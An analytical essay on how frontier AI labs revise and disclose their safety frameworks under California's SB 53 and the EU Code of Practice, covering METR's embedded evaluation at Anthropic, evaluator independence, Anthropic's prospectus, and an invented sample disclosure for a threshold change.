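California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they make a "material modification", they have thirty days to publish the new text and a justification. The Act doesn't define that phrase, as Zhu points out in *Silent Revision*, so each developer initially decides which edits it has to justify.

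SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule therefore deters lying more than rationalization, because executives who gave a reason they knew to be false would be taking a legal risk, while those who had persuaded themselves of a reasonable one would probably be safe.

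Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the bad publicity from a violation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. The public may see less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to deal with serious risks.

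xAI's revision of June 2026 looks like an obvious case for the Californian duty. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published account of any of them. Zhu doesn't allege a breach, and xAI might argue that none of the changes was material in the Act's sense. But the company had just removed its numerical limit on how often a model may lie, which is hard to describe as a matter of wording.

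Other companies' accounts didn't become more complete after SB 53 took effect either. Zhu found a slightly higher rate of silent changes in the five revisions after it took effect than in the three before, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

### A reason and a list

A company can justify a revision well without disclosing everything it changed. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". It kept only a clause on third-party evaluation that left the decision to OpenAI. The company didn't mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

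Someone trying to tell strategic updating from rationalization also needs the list of changes, so that she can match each reason to the ones it explains. Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0 of its RSP, which contained 86 material changes. Ambiguous tests may be a good reason to reword a threshold, but they don't explain why a company would stop keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. If a lab defends only the revision as a whole, a good reason for some changes can seem to justify the rest.

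Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment, and the direction of each change, in a form that readers can check against the text. A longer explanation is a poor substitute, since companies that published more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, while the number of words made less difference. The list would also help auditors, because an auditor who compares a lab's conduct only with its current policy will mistake every rule that was weakened without announcement for the original.

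Companies could comply with such a duty in form alone. Zhu warns that they might publish redlines that mark every edit without flagging the ones that matter. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, for example, gave no direction for two of the five material changes. A lab could also bundle several weakenings into one item, or label a vaguer rule as a clearer one. A regulator could discourage this by tracing a sample of commitments itself and publishing any changes missing from the company's list. The AI Office already receives the documents it would need. A list would also make California's rule on false statements more useful, because a lab that called an incomplete list complete would be making a claim others could disprove.

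### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic now has two frameworks, the voluntary RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025. Anthropic presented the second as the document that meets SB 53's publication requirement, so the legal duties apply most clearly to it. Anthropic may have to pay a penalty if it breaks a promise in the compliance framework, but it mainly risks its reputation if it rewrites a promise that appears only in the RSP.

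Nathan Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployment (the company's own use of its models). Internal use matters because a lab's most capable models exist for months before anyone outside can use them, and staff use them to build the next ones. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from internal use, but a developer can describe how it assesses those risks without promising to stop at any particular risk level.

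According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the compliance framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. This defense has some merit, because if every goal in the RSP carried a possible penalty, Anthropic's lawyers would probably delete the ambitious ones, and outsiders would lose a useful record of the company's aims. But the arrangement leaves the more demanding promises in the RSP, the document Anthropic can change most freely. Outsiders can test Calvin's complaint by checking whether each RSP commitment has a counterpart in the compliance framework. The security-audit commitments, which became vaguer when Anthropic moved them, support his complaint.

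Anthropic goes further than the Act requires in one respect, by promising a changelog as well as a justification within thirty days of a material update. The changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them. It keeps old versions of the RSP online and could easily do the same for the framework.

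### What outside reviewers have found

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. It gave METR unpublished material to check the argument. METR (2026) wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging such things about their own work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

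Mowshowitz summarized a later METR review, in October, as questioning Anthropic's method while affirming that the risk was low. The risk can be low even if the argument for it is weak, but the method is better evidence of the company's motives than the conclusion is. A company that accepts weak evidence for a convenient answer may do so again when it next revises its policy. An observer would want to know whether it also accepts weak evidence for inconvenient answers.

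METR then studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave METR internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

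These estimates are close to the doubling in speed that Anthropic uses in its threshold for automated AI research. They don't prove that Anthropic has crossed it, because METR measured one company's progress on tasks that are easy to check and used a later baseline than the one Anthropic set in February. But outsiders now have an independent figure to compare with Anthropic's own finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November to publish an analysis of where the company stands against the RSP.

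Readers can't check METR's figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish's defence, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. OpenAI had given the same two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Anthropic could do better by marking each deletion with its reason and letting METR say whether it agreed.

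### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Six people from METR had started at Anthropic by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's plan for three levels of access.

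| Level | What evaluators receive | What they may publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats |
| 2 | More information | Their findings, without approval but subject to redactions | Nobody named so far |
| 3 | Access like an employee's | The same as level 2 | METR |

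The METR team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to what the team sees.

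METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are better than outsiders had reason to expect, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

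Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what evaluators need, including expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that freedom to publish is another of the company's conditions. SecureBio doesn't yet have that freedom, though Anthropic will consider expanding its rights after it finishes reviewing part of the August Risk Report.

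The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly, while METR uses its own funds. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

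Anthropic describes the embedded evaluators' job as verifying that it keeps its safety commitments, finding blind spots and reporting incidents. That covers whether the company follows its policy, but doesn't clearly extend to why it changes the policy. METR could perhaps treat revisions as one of the "practices" it may write about. Its staff can talk to employees and follow decisions as they happen, so they could find out whether somebody first gave a particular reason before or after the company had settled on the change. They would still miss some of the discussion, because lawyers probably help draft any policy that has legal consequences, and their advice is off limits.

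An explicit remit would be simple to write. Whenever Anthropic loosened a commitment, the evaluators would read the drafts and board papers, interview the people involved, and publish their opinion on whether the stated reasons matched what they found. They could detect a reason the company had added at the end of the process, though not a bias that everyone there shared.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

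Critics doubt that METR is independent enough of Anthropic to judge it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

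METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but friendships and the hope of a future job at the lab can also bias reviewers. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is a better defence, because an organisation protecting the company would have had little reason to publish it. METR has written that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate and that the company deleted the most useful evidence from a report.

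Accenture raises a different problem because it helps companies and governments adopt AI. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators with no other significant commercial business with the labs and no payment that depends on their findings. A reader of Accenture's evaluations would need to know how much of its adoption work involves Claude, and what would happen to that work if Accenture published something damaging.

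Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Six evaluators are few for a company of about 5,300 people. The second objection is more serious, because evaluators who can lose their access may soften a criticism to keep it, and readers can't see what the evaluators left out. Commenting on METR's pilot assessment of several labs, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a reader pointed out a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently at any time. METR had also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

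Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't send its examiners home. In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would remove much of this difference if the law also let someone other than the lab choose them. Until then, Anthropic could promise to announce within a few days if an evaluator left or lost access, and to let the evaluator publicly explain why.

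### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, called an S-1 in the United States. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in the prospectus than it does in a blog post.

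Anthropic gives its purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the document for Anthropic's share sale, and also quotes the warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve" it. Anthropic filled 93 of the document's 335 pages with *risk factors*, the things that could go wrong for investors. One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns an AI lab, used only 38 pages for risk factors in its own share sale, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

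Risk factors inform investors and protect the company. An investor can hardly complain that Anthropic hid a danger it had described in detail, and courts may disregard an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Companies therefore have good reason to list almost every risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, says long lists are common. The protection has limits, since a company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

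The warning about Anthropic's purpose is almost useless for judging its motives. Lawyers would recommend the same sentence to a company devoted to its mission and to one about to abandon it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Statements of belief aren't much better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that leading the industry makes AI safer, investors couldn't sue them just for being mistaken.

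More specific statements are more useful, particularly where they differ from what the company tells the public. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Both positions can be honest if the plan keeps people in charge. But anyone who reads only the essay will underestimate how much the business depends on getting close to what Amodei wants to restrict.

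Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He was partly wrong, since five weeks later the company delayed releases and imposed a waiting period on its own research. A careful company may promise investors less restraint than it intends to show so that it can't disappoint them.

According to the prospectus, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. New shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to make Anthropic put returns first, or to make it keep a promise. If Anthropic loosens another pledge, its leaders may cite competition or the cost of computing power, but they won't be able to say that shareholders outvoted them.

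### A disclosure for one policy change

A lab could put most of what an outsider needs on a single page. The example below is for an imaginary lab, and everything in it is invented except the threshold edit, which Google DeepMind actually made to its threshold for AI that speeds up research.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | The model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" |
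| New text | The model "has been used" to do so, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Direction | Weaker. A model no longer counts until someone uses it this way, and the rule has lost its number and its baseline |
| Evidence | Three teams measured the pace of progress from the same data and got 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1 times the old rate. The lab attaches their methods |
| Dates | Proposed 3 March. Third estimate finished 20 April. Board approval 2 June. In force 1 August. The lab will judge the one model now in testing under both texts |
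| Dissent | Two of the nine safety staff consulted wanted to keep "2x" and publish the range of estimates |
| Conflicts of interest | Everyone who approved the change owns shares. Under the old text, the model in testing might have needed three more months of work |
| Condition for reversal | The number returns when two independent groups, using the same method, get results within 25% of each other |

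An attentive reader would notice that someone proposed the change seven weeks before the last estimate was ready, and that the evidence explains why the lab dropped the number but not why it dropped the word "can". Neither proves rationalization, but the reader now knows to ask about both. The first two estimates might already have disagreed in March, and the lab might have had a good reason for removing "can".

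Some entries would need an outside check. A lab could keep its list of dissenters short by consulting only people who agreed, so an embedded evaluator should ask who else knew about the proposal. Declaring the conflict of interest wouldn't remove it, as the experiment with jars of coins showed, so the lab should also get an opinion from someone who owns no shares in it.

Completing the whole table for every edit would make the important edits hard to find. Anthropic would have needed 86 tables for version 3.0. A lab could complete the full table only for changes to what triggers a safeguard, what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and who decides. For every other edit, it could give the old text, the new text and the direction of the change on one line.
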